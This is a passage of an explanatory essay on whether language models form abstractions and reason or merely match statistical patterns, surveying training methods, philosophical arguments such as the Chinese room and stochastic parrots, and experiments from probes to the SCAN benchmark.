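# Whether AI systems form abstractions and reason, and the reply that it is "just statistics"

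## What counts as abstraction and as reasoning

Language models are neural networks that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write programs and solve problems. Researchers disagree about how to describe what these systems do when they answer correctly. Some hold that the models form general concepts and reason with them, while others hold that they reproduce patterns from their training text in new arrangements. This disagreement has continued as results have improved. In May 2026 a model disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture in geometry. OpenAI, which built it, described it as a general-purpose model rather than one made for mathematics. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and it is correct. Informed people still disagree about whether the model reasoned its way to it.

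Two views appear in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Sébastien Bubeck, of OpenAI's technical staff, described the model as "reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, admires the result but suspects that such models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text. He places this between reasoning and pattern matching, but closer to pattern matching, which means answering by similarity to examples seen before, without a rule that holds beyond them. Quanta Magazine presents this as his working hypothesis. The two disagree partly about what happens inside the model and partly about what counts as reasoning.

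### How developers train a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a numerical weight. Training changes the weights a little at a time so as to reduce some measure of error. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position in a text it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens before it:

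P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the example of "To be or not to", after which a good model puts most of the probability on "be". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. If "be" had a probability of 0.9, the error is about 0.1; if it had 0.01, the error is about 4.6. In pretraining, developers repeat this over a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. To write, it picks a likely next token, adds it and runs again on the longer text.

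Later training changes a language model's objective. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks. Their team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to a set of prompts, then trained GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, to imitate them. The contractors also ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, was trained to predict their preferences. Finally, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable. The contractors preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Such training rewards answers that raters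 like, which can include answers that only sound well argued.

Training on checked answers puts a rule in place of the raters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an unusually pure case, a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It received problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and a program compared its final answer with the known one or ran its code against prepared tests. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt's reward r counted relative to the rest of the group:

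Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt counts +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. The model also earned a reward for separating its working from its answer, but no reward depended on whether the working was sound. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the attempts grew longer, with more checking and changes of approach. Researchers call the working a chain of thought, and they call a model that has learned to write it before answering a reasoning model.

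Developers now combine these methods. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the training sequence for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open family of models: pretraining and two continuations of it, imitation of written-out solutions, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. This sequence matters to the dispute because the later stages train the model towards something other than likely text, and because a reward for the final answer alone doesn't determine how the model reaches it.

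### Abstraction and reasoning

An abstraction is a rule or representation that captures what different cases share and applies to new cases with different surface details. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, uses addition as an example in her 2023 essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?*. Someone who can reason about addition can add any two numbers, and can soon add in other number bases after learning about them. In base ten, 23 + 37 is 60. In base eight, one carries at eight instead of ten, so 3 + 7 leaves 2 and carries 1, and the answer is 62. Someone who knows the rule for carrying only has to change one number in it to get this answer, while someone who has only memorized base-ten sums will write 60.

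Reasoning is reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps that support it. For example, if a shop closes at six, it is now half past five, and the bus takes forty minutes, then there is no point in going today. If the shop closes at seven instead, the conclusion changes, because it depended on the closing time. Someone who says "too late" because late-afternoon trips usually fail gives the same answer by pattern matching, and will keep giving it after the shop extends its hours. Reasoning normally requires abstraction, since a step that supports a conclusion in one case should support the corresponding conclusion in others. Abstraction does not require reasoning, though. A child who sees that an upturned crate will do as a seat has abstracted, perhaps without any intermediate steps.

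Philosophers' standards for reasoning vary widely, as Millière and Buckner show in their survey. For Paul Boghossian, a thinker draws an inference only if she takes her premises to justify her conclusion. Language models fail this standard if they have no beliefs or other attitudes, however well they score on tests. Nicholas Shea distinguishes processes by whether they depend on specific content. Going from "Curiosity killed the" to "cat" depends on those particular words, whereas the rule that takes one from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" works whatever P and Q are about. More permissive accounts, including Buckner's, also count flexible judgements of similarity and the use of mental maps as reasoning, so on these accounts animals without language can reason. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where participants stood in different parts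 of a room to show how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI. There was almost no consensus on how to define "reasoning" in AI, or on whether AI systems have any such core property.

Experiments can't show whether Boghossian's standard is right, but they can provide evidence about Shea's distinction, because a procedure that ignores content should differ from one that depends on it, in both the network's behavior and its internal workings.

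Understanding is a separate matter, and harder to define. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, tie human understanding to concepts, meaning mental models of things, situations and oneself that include knowledge of causes. They concede that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition. The mathematician Michael Harris observes in a June 2026 essay for Boston Review that even within mathematics, philosophers each define understanding differently. Whether a system is conscious, meaning that it has experiences, is another question. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists accept that people often reason unconsciously, and on that view, showing that a model reasons would not help settle whether it has experiences.

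### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a system scores on a test, from competence, which is the ability the test is meant to measure. A system can score well without having the ability, or score poorly despite having it, so test scores alone don't settle whether a model can reason.

Mitchell and Krakauer recount how BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, got a near-human score on a test of argument comprehension without having the ability the test was meant to measure. One item argued that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model had to choose whether "grand theft auto is a felony" or "grand theft auto is not a felony" fitted the argument. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the right choice.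 When they altered the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. Researchers call such an unintended regularity a shortcut.

GPT-3 could score low on a task it was able to do. Ouyang and colleagues found that it could answer questions about computer code, but only with careful prompting; given a plain instruction, it usually did something else. A tester who used plain instructions would have concluded that it lacked the ability. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* describes how an even smaller change, adding "Let's think step by step" to a problem, substantially raised a model's scores with the same weights. The phrase may have brought out an ability the model already had. Or the written steps may give the model room for computation that it cannot fit into a single pass, so that the ability belongs to the model together with its written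 working, much as most people can do long division only with paper. On either reading, the lower score understated what the system could do.

### Four kinds of evidence

The more careful sceptics accept that language models produce text that no one has written before. They claim, as Millière and Buckner state it, that the models succeed by interpolation and fail at extrapolation. Interpolation means handling cases similar enough to the training examples to be well supported by them; extrapolation means handling cases with little or no such support. This distinction depends on what counts as similar. A sum in base eight looks almost exactly like a sum in base ten but follows a different rule, so two researchers can agree on every fact about the training data and still disagree on whether a test item is new.

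The most direct check is a distribution shift, a planned difference between the training examples and the test examples. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which subject and verb were adjacent. The models still made the verb agree when many words came between, which memory of adjacent pairs cannot explain. This method requires control over the training data, which outsiders don't have for commercial models, so they often compare problems published before and after the training data ends. In 2023 Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 programming problems published before that date and none of 10 published afterwards. Twenty problems are few, and the later ones may have been harder, but a gap that wide is difficult to explain without memorization. Unsolved problems provide the strictest version of this check because,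 as the 2026 essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* remarks, a model cannot have memorized a solution that did not exist. It may still have retrieved the pieces of the solution from its training data.

A test that is easier to run keeps the task but changes its surface or its conventions. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* describes a study in which Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 what short programs would print, first in ordinary Python, which numbers the items of a list from zero, and then in an invented variant that numbers them from one. They also asked whether chess moves were legal after knights and bishops had swapped starting positions. GPT-4 did much worse on the altered versions, though often better than chance. This shows that its success depended partly on familiar forms, but also that something carried over. Wu and colleagues concluded that memorization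 and reasoning lie on a continuum. Unfamiliar conventions slow people down too, so without human scores on the same altered task, we cannot tell whether GPT-4's drop is larger than a competent reasoner's would be. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and its scores are weak evidence about current models.

Errors can show how someone reached an answer, which a score alone does not. The person who writes 60 for the sum in base eight has revealed a procedure. Razeghi and colleagues found that some earlier GPT-style models did arithmetic much better with numbers that were frequent in their training text than with rare ones. Remembered sums would produce that pattern, and a general rule would not. Models also make some mistakes that people make. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, and Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found the same bias in language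 models, which were more accurate when the content of a problem agreed with its logic. Silly mistakes therefore don't show that a model does not reason, because the same argument would apply to people. But the shared bias doesn't establish that models and people reach their mistakes in the same way, since a model could have picked it up from text that biased people wrote.

Behaviour alone is therefore consistent with several mechanisms, and the remaining kind of evidence comes from inside the network. The standard example is grammatical number. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer and singular. To study how a model gets this right, researchers record the network's internal activity as it processes many sentences, and train a probe, a small classifier, to tell from that activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe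 succeeds on new sentences, the activity carries information about number, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use a causal intervention, in which they change the activity and see whether the output changes as predicted. When Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased the information about number, the model's verb agreement got worse.

Millière and Buckner describe how the same tools could diagnose a mistake. Suppose the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the probe classifies the subject as plural, and shifting the activity towards singular makes the model write "is", then the model wrongly represented the subject as plural and used that representation to choose the verb. Probes can also mislead. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on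 negations of the same statements, because they had learned something that only correlated with truth in the examples.

Reasoning takes several steps, whereas grammatical number is a single fact about a sentence. Y. Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to follow chains of assignments in simple programs, where one variable takes its value from a second, which takes it from a third. By intervening on the network's activity, they found a mechanism that traced the chain whatever the names and values were, and that had developed out of cruder methods tied to particular content. This mechanism meets much of Shea's description, though the network was built for the purpose. The models that solve research problems are harder to examine because their developers keep the inner workings secret. In language models trained on ordinary text, G. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a circuit, a part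 of the network that does a particular job, that solves syllogisms independently of their content. Other parts of the same network, which encode knowledge about the world, could override the circuit when the logical conclusion contradicted that knowledge.

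## The argument that language models are just statistics, and the replies

People who call a language model "just statistics" can mean four things. They may mean that the model only predicts tokens, because its training objective was to predict the next one. They may mean that it cannot have learned what words mean, because its training data was text alone, without the world the text describes. They may mean that its internal mechanism relies on which words tend to go together and that it has learned no rules. Or they may be predicting that it will do well near its training examples and badly away from them.

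Parts of this argument are true by construction. Developers wrote the program that pretrains language models on next-token prediction, so no experiment is needed to establish that it does. Nor is one needed to establish that a model was trained only on text, where this is so, though many current models also learn from images. But it takes further argument to conclude from these facts that the model does nothing else or cannot learn meaning. Claims about mechanism always need evidence from inside the network, and claims about failure always need evidence from tests with a distribution shift. A model could learn only from text, and only by next-token prediction, and still end up with a general rule.

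### A table and a procedure

Suppose a learner sees 8,000 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, picked at random, with their answers. It could store them in a lookup table, with an entry for 37 + 48 that reads 85. Or it could learn to carry, adding 7 and 8 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 3, 4 and 1 to get 8. Both methods score 100% on the 8,000 sums. The table has no entries for the other 2,000, so a learner relying on it can only guess, while carrying gets every one right. Carrying also gives the right answer for 347 + 586, which is outside the table's range.

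The training objective does not distinguish the two. The average error on these sums is

L = −(1/8000) Σ log P(correct answer | the two numbers)

where Σ adds up the 8,000 training examples. The table and the procedure both give each correct answer a probability of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so L is 0 for both. The other 2,000 sums do not appear in the formula. What a learner does with them depends on other things, such as the design of the network, its size and the way training changes its weights. Size could matter because the table needs 8,000 entries, whereas carrying needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for the carry.

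A good score on the 2,000 unseen sums would not settle the matter either, because a learner could get one without carrying. A table that ignores order can answer 48 + 37 from its entry for 37 + 48. With a random split, that alone yields about 1,584 of the 2,000, or 79%. A learner could also average neighbouring entries. If 37 + 48 is missing but the table has 84 for 37 + 47 and 86 for 37 + 49, the average is 85, which is correct. This is literally interpolation, and it fails on 347 + 586, which has no neighbours in the table. Longer numbers therefore help separate averaging from carrying, but a learner that carries correctly may also fail on three-digit numbers if it has room for only two columns. Telling the two apart then requires studying the learner's errors or looking inside it, as researchers have done with small networks trained on a related task.

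In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds conversations by looking up the user's words in a giant database of all possible exchanges and returning the stored reply. By design it talks as well as an intelligent person, and Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. The sceptics are right that no test score, however high, establishes how a system produced its answers.

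Language models are not literal Blockheads. Millière and Buckner cite studies showing that models memorize some training passages word for word, but also write text found nowhere in their training corpus, and that the amount they can memorize is limited. Even if a conversation had only ten sensible continuations at each token, a database covering 100 tokens would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A model that converses well must therefore use a method that needs less storage than a full table, but averaging neighbours is also such a method.

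### The Chinese room, the octopus and the parrot

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching one set of symbols with another by their shapes. Without knowing it, he receives questions and hands back answers. If the rules are good enough, people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the capacity of a mind to have thoughts about things. He held that certain brain processes produce it in people and animals.

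The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* collects the standard replies. One is that the man is only a part, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, and still not understand. Others proposed putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms, and he answered that the cameras would only deliver more symbols. Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle's answers succeed.

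According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle's Chinese room argument is intended to show that digital computers can never understand language or think. But it has limited bearing on whether they form abstractions. Searle, who imagines himself in the room following a rule book, assumes that the room's answers are all correct, so he predicts no failure that a test could find. If the rule book explained how to add Chinese numerals, including how to carry, he could follow that rule to add numbers he had never seen, without knowing that the characters stood for numbers. So although the argument may show that a program is not enough for meaning, it does not show that a language model has no general rules.

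Emily Bender and Alexander Koller moved the argument from programs to training data in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They take meaning to be a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, which is usually about something outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at noticing statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and replies in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it gets by with the kind of enthusiastic answer B used to give, although it could not build one. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a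 weapon from them. The octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what A is talking about and B never wrote anything it could use as an answer.

Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predict a failure. How well their prediction applies to language models depends on the data. The octopus has overheard only two people, whereas a model's training text includes much about bears, sticks and weapons, and current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. A sceptic can reply that the chatbots are repeating people's written advice, and that a fair test needs an emergency nobody has written about. The argument then becomes a claim that models fail on situations outside their training data, which experiments can test.

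The slogan came a year later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. The paper is mainly about the risks of ever larger models. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training data, guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. It argues that readers supply the coherence themselves, because they are used to working out what a speaker means. Taken literally, "haphazardly" is a claim about mechanism, and the experiments on subject–verb agreement are evidence against it, although a model could get agreement right without knowing what keys and cabinets are.

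### Statistics as the simpler explanation

Bender and Koller reasoned from what goes into training, whereas Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, asks what best explains the resulting behaviour. She proposes a necessary condition for understanding, the Functioning Criterion, which requires that the meanings of a system's internal states help to causally explain what the system does. According to her Semantic Hypothesis, language models have some form of understanding and so meet this condition. According to the Statistical Hypothesis, they respond only to where and how often words occur. Because people use words systematically to say things, these patterns correlate strongly with meaning, so a system that tracks only the patterns will produce text that looks meaningful. Proponents of both hypotheses accept this correlation. Titus argues that if it is enough to explain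 the behaviour, we should prefer the Statistical Hypothesis because it is simpler.

Titus's most detailed example is the Linda problem from psychology. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice, and they tend to judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017 Bhatia reproduced this error with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. He averaged the vectors for the description and found the result closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller". Titus points out that descriptions like Linda's tend to occur in text near the word "feminist", which is enough to explain the result without assuming a humanlike judgement about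 what is typical of whom.

Her explanation is convincing for word vectors, because we know what the program computes. It is less clear what the Statistical Hypothesis excludes for a large language model. Titus counts the probability that a given word comes next as a statistic of occurrence. The most probable continuation of "37 + 48 =" is 85, and if that sum never appeared in the training text, a good way to find the continuation is to add. A model that added by carrying digits would then be responding to a statistic of occurrence, and the hypothesis would be compatible with what it was meant to rule out. If the hypothesis is instead that models use only records of which words appear together, it is a definite claim about mechanism and could turn out false. Simplicity doesn't settle the question in advance either, because carrying is more sophisticated than a table of 8,000 sums but much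 shorter to write down.

Titus says that causal interventions would count against her view if they supported an account of the network in terms of meanings and showed that it fits better than a rival account in terms of word statistics. The best case she knew of was a version of BERT that Geiger and colleagues had analysed in this way. She gave it little weight because that version had been given extra training on hand-labelled sentences to make it detect the structure in question. In 2025, G. Kim and colleagues found a circuit for syllogisms that had developed in models trained on ordinary text, so this objection does not apply to it. But the circuit concerns the form of an argument more than the meanings of its words.

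Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, make a similar case about abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis that would explain an observation. For example, someone who comes home to a wet lawn might infer that it rained, and a careful person would also consider the sprinkler. In their view, language models are stochastic at their core and only appear to perform abduction. They imagine a user asking why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model mentions a weak battery and thickened oil, then says the battery is the most likely cause based on the user's description, although the user has described nothing except the cold. The model picks a cause because people who answer such questions usually do. Similarly, a model given the word "smoke" predicts the word "fire" rather than inferring that something is burning, as a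 person who sees smoke would.

They also hold that models generate explanations but do not test them, and that this is true even of reasoning models, which produce their chains of thought by predicting tokens too. They concede that models can recombine known pieces in new ways, and that what models learn about causes from text is often enough to answer causal questions correctly.

The car example is an invented illustration of how an answer could look like abduction without being it. It is not evidence that models produce their answers that way. The word "stochastic" does not help the argument much either. Chance comes in when the software picks a token from the model's probabilities, and it plays no part if the software always takes the most probable token. The model calculates those probabilities, and the dispute is about what that calculation does. A model that wrote out each step of a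 carrying procedure in arithmetic would be performing that procedure by predicting tokens.

Floridi and colleagues also write that a language model "proves nothing". Five months later, a model disproved the geometry conjecture discussed at the start of the previous section, so the claim is now false as a description of what models output. They can still maintain that the model made no inferences internally, but that requires evidence about how the model works internally.

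### What follows from the training objective

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the step from "developers trained it to predict tokens" to "it only predicts tokens, so it cannot reason". They find two mistakes in it. It overlooks later training, which optimizes models for other things, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. The sums illustrate the second mistake, since "it minimizes L" is equally true of the table and the carrying procedure.

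The argument is fallacious, but its conclusion may still be true of a particular model. Some facts about how a model is built do limit what it can do. Millière and Buckner mention proofs from complexity theory that transformers, the network design behind most language models, cannot solve certain problems under certain constraints. These proofs depend on the details of the design, and the limits can change when the design changes or when the model is allowed to write intermediate steps. Facts about the training data can also make a surprising ability less impressive, as when a model that produces plausible chess moves turns out to have been trained on text containing thousands of recorded games.

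Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, borrow the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's mocking name for such arguments, "Justaism". If language models are just next-token predictors, they write, then people are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. A simple objective can evidently produce a complicated system. They admit that the cases differ. Our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than internet text, and competition for resources may have favoured abilities that predicting text does not.

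The analogy with evolution shows that a simple objective can produce a complex system. But it gives no reason to expect any particular system to reason, because natural selection also produced bacteria, which don't reason. Hussain and colleagues try to narrow this gap by pointing out that people had reasons for writing what they wrote, so a model that learned to represent those reasons would predict the text better. Reasoning is therefore useful to a language model, but so are shortcuts, which may be easier to learn.

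They do not direct the charge of Justaism at Searle or at Bender and Koller, who state what they think is missing and argue for it. They also leave open whether next-token prediction leads to cognition or prevents it, and write that answering this needs more theory and more experiments.

### Meaning from other people's words, and from rewards

Bender and Koller's argument needs a different kind of reply, about how words get their meaning. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the view that a word can refer to something through a chain of use. For example, parents name a child, other people pick up the name, and someone at the end of the chain can refer to that person despite knowing almost nothing about them or having false beliefs about them. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model trained on human writing could belong to such a chain.

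Kripke holds that each speaker must intend to use a name as the person they got it from did. The main difficulty, as Millière and Buckner explain, is that it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Koch replies that developers build models to continue past usage, and that this takes the place of the speaker's intention. Pepp would drop the requirement, since she thinks mechanical repetition can pass on a name. New names are harder to account for. A model can draw a picture out of typed characters and name its parts, and no chain of earlier use connects those names to the parts.

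If reference can be inherited, the octopus refers to coconuts when it sends the word "coconut", because it got the word from A and B. But it still can't help against the bear. If this reply is right, a model's sentences can be about the world, but that tells us little about whether the model can reason about what they describe.

Piantadosi and Hill instead locate meaning in the relations between concepts. The word "justice", for example, does not point to an object. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025), an essay defending their view, gives the example of a postage stamp, which one can largely explain through payment, letters and delivery. Text contains much evidence about such relations, and models trained only on text even recover important parts of the similarity relations among colours. The theory faces old objections. If every meaning depends on all the others, a change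 to one threatens to change them all, and relations among symbols do not obviously determine what would make a sentence true. Block, who developed a version of the theory, also required links to perception and action. The theory bears on reasoning because the relations include inferences, such as the one from "this letter has no stamp" to "someone still has to pay". Millière and Buckner note that a model may have learned these inferences or only correlations that usually accompany them, which is again the dispute about mechanism.

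The essay also points out that training has changed since 2020. Developers now use reinforcement learning over many steps, which the essay says took half of the computation for training xAI's model Grok 4. This training directs a model towards goals, has it try sequences of actions that were not in its pretraining text, and uses rewards to tie its output to consequences. The proportion differs between models, and Hussain and colleagues, also writing in 2025, say that pretraining uses the vast majority of data and computation. The essay grants that language models still lack grounding in fundamental ways compared with people.

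Reinforcement learning weakens the argument from data. Bender and Koller's second example is a system that learns from Java programs, with no compiler and no samples of what the programs do, and must then predict what a program will output. Developers supply what that system lacked when they run a model's code against tests and reward the model for passing. Titus could cite OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT's reinforcement learning had no source of truth, but in mathematics and programming, programs that check answers now provide one.

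However, rewards don't determine the mechanism any more than prediction did. If a learner gets one point for each correct sum among the 8,000, it can score all 8,000 points with either the table or the carrying procedure.

### Pattern matching in people

Sceptics often cite errors that depend on irrelevant details as a sign that a model matches patterns, and they assume that people reason better. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested that assumption on 142 people and 46 language models, using 433 short problems about everyday situations. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. It is still north. People did somewhat worse on such problems when the landmark was a nearby object, such as a painting. In another, a drink or a dish is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. When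 it was coffee, 79% of people correctly answered that it gets colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

People chose the right one of two answers 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A second group tended to repeat its mistakes when the same problems came up again, so the errors weren't simply due to carelessness. Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small model from Google, was less accurate than people but had trouble with the same kinds of problem. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, its results correlated with human accuracy at 0.89, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

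Studdiford and Lupyan then intervened on the model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from other words in the text. They replaced a head's activity on one problem with its activity on a slightly different one. The difference changed the correct answer in some pairs, as when "north" became "south", but not in others, as when a painting became a mountain. This let them sort the heads by whether they were more sensitive to the abstract relation or to the content. Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the model's agreement with people much more than switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads, which reduced it less than switching off heads at random.

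The sceptics are partly right about how models of this kind work. The interventions provide causal evidence that the models rely on content where only the abstract relation should matter. But the resulting errors are no stronger evidence against reasoning in models than they are in people.

The evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about models, because no experiment switched off parts of the participants' brains. As with the bias that Lampinen and colleagues found, people and models making the same mistakes does not show that they use the same process. Studdiford and Lupyan also acknowledge that some of the problems are ambiguous. For example, a reader may reasonably suppose that someone who turns on a stove near a stew means to heat the stew.

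People can do more than match patterns. Someone who gets the painting wrong can think again and see the mistake, and most adults can add long numbers with pen and paper. A sceptic can therefore restate the objection as a claim that people can also follow rules, while language models can only match patterns. The scores of the strongest models in the study make this harder to maintain. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 87%, and they resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people often made. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models have learned to form abstractions better suited to the task, rather than more abstract representations in general. They did not examine the inner workings of either model, and the scores fit either explanation.

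## Recombining familiar words in new commands

The claim that statistics cannot produce rules is older than language models. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky compared two strings of words:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

English speakers recognize "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" as ungrammatical, though both are nonsense. Chomsky assumed that neither sentence, nor any part of one, had ever appeared in ordinary English. He concluded that every statistical model would reject both as equally remote from English, so a summary of which words follow which could never be a grammar.

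The conclusion follows only if a model gives zero probability to whatever it has not seen, as Pereira (2000) pointed out in *Formal grammar and information theory*. A table of word pairs does that, but statisticians had published methods for avoiding it before Chomsky wrote. Pereira's own model learned 16 classes from newspaper text and used them to estimate how likely a word y is to follow a word x:

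P(y | x) = Σ P(class | x) × P(y | class)

where Σ adds up the 16 classes. If "green" usually comes before words from a class that includes many nouns, then "green ideas" gets some probability even if no newspaper ever printed it. The model made the first sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the second. This refutes the claim about every statistical model, but a model that looks back only one word still can't make a verb agree with a distant subject. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *Furious sleeping continues* (2023), accepts the refutation and still holds that people's knowledge of syntax differs in kind from a language model's. He adds that proving this would take more than one pair of sentences, and that the internet has by now repeated Chomsky's example too often for it to test anything.

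### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a different objection, this one to neural networks as a theory of the mind. Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". They called this systematicity, meaning that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others built from the same parts. The usual explanation is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. A mind that stores the first thought as I(a, b, c), a relation with three places, has everything it needs to form I(b, c, a). A neural network represents a sentence as a pattern of activity across many units, which need not contain separate parts for Ann and Bill, so a network could in principle handle one sentence and not the other.

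Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the point with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could use the language with only a list of the four, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four rather than just three. Analysing the sentences into a, b and R would explain it.

On this argument, neural networks either fail to be systematic or succeed by implementing a system of symbols. In the second case, they describe the mind's hardware and leave the symbolic theory of thought intact. Fodor and Pylyshyn had "no principled objection" to this possibility, as Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) note in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. Only the first possibility predicts anything about test scores. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), if it is right, networks should do worse than people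 on tasks that require recombining familiar parts.

### The SCAN commands

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built such a task, SCAN, and described it in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). A network reads a command in simplified English and must write out the corresponding actions. There are 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 possible commands, such as these:

| Command | Correct actions |
|---|---|
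| walk around right | RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |
| run left after jump twice | JUMP JUMP LTURN RUN |

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard design for translation. They split the commands into training and test sets in several ways, and the results varied greatly with the split.

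| Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

A learner with the rule "to do x twice, do x and then do x again" can jump twice once it knows what "jump" means. The networks had seen "walk twice" and "run twice" but could not transfer the pattern to "jump". They did better with "turn left" because they had seen its action, LTURN, in many contexts, such as the answers to commands like "walk left". When Lake and Baroni added 8 combinations with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%, a more gradual improvement than a learner who had grasped the rule would show.

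The networks also made odd errors. One failed on "jump right and turn left" even though it handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly. On the long commands, networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When the experimenters forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

It is debatable whether the "jump" test was fair, because "jump" never appeared with other words in the training set, and a learner could reasonably take that as a fact about the word. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) makes this point, attributing the failure to real biases in the training data. Its own network, which processed syntax and meaning separately, did much better. Lake and Baroni had already conceded that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action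 as walking. In a follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), they and João Loula instead tested new arrangements of words that had appeared in other combinations during training, such as "jump around right". They found more generalization than before, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that they again concluded that the networks had not learned to compose.

### New words and new structures

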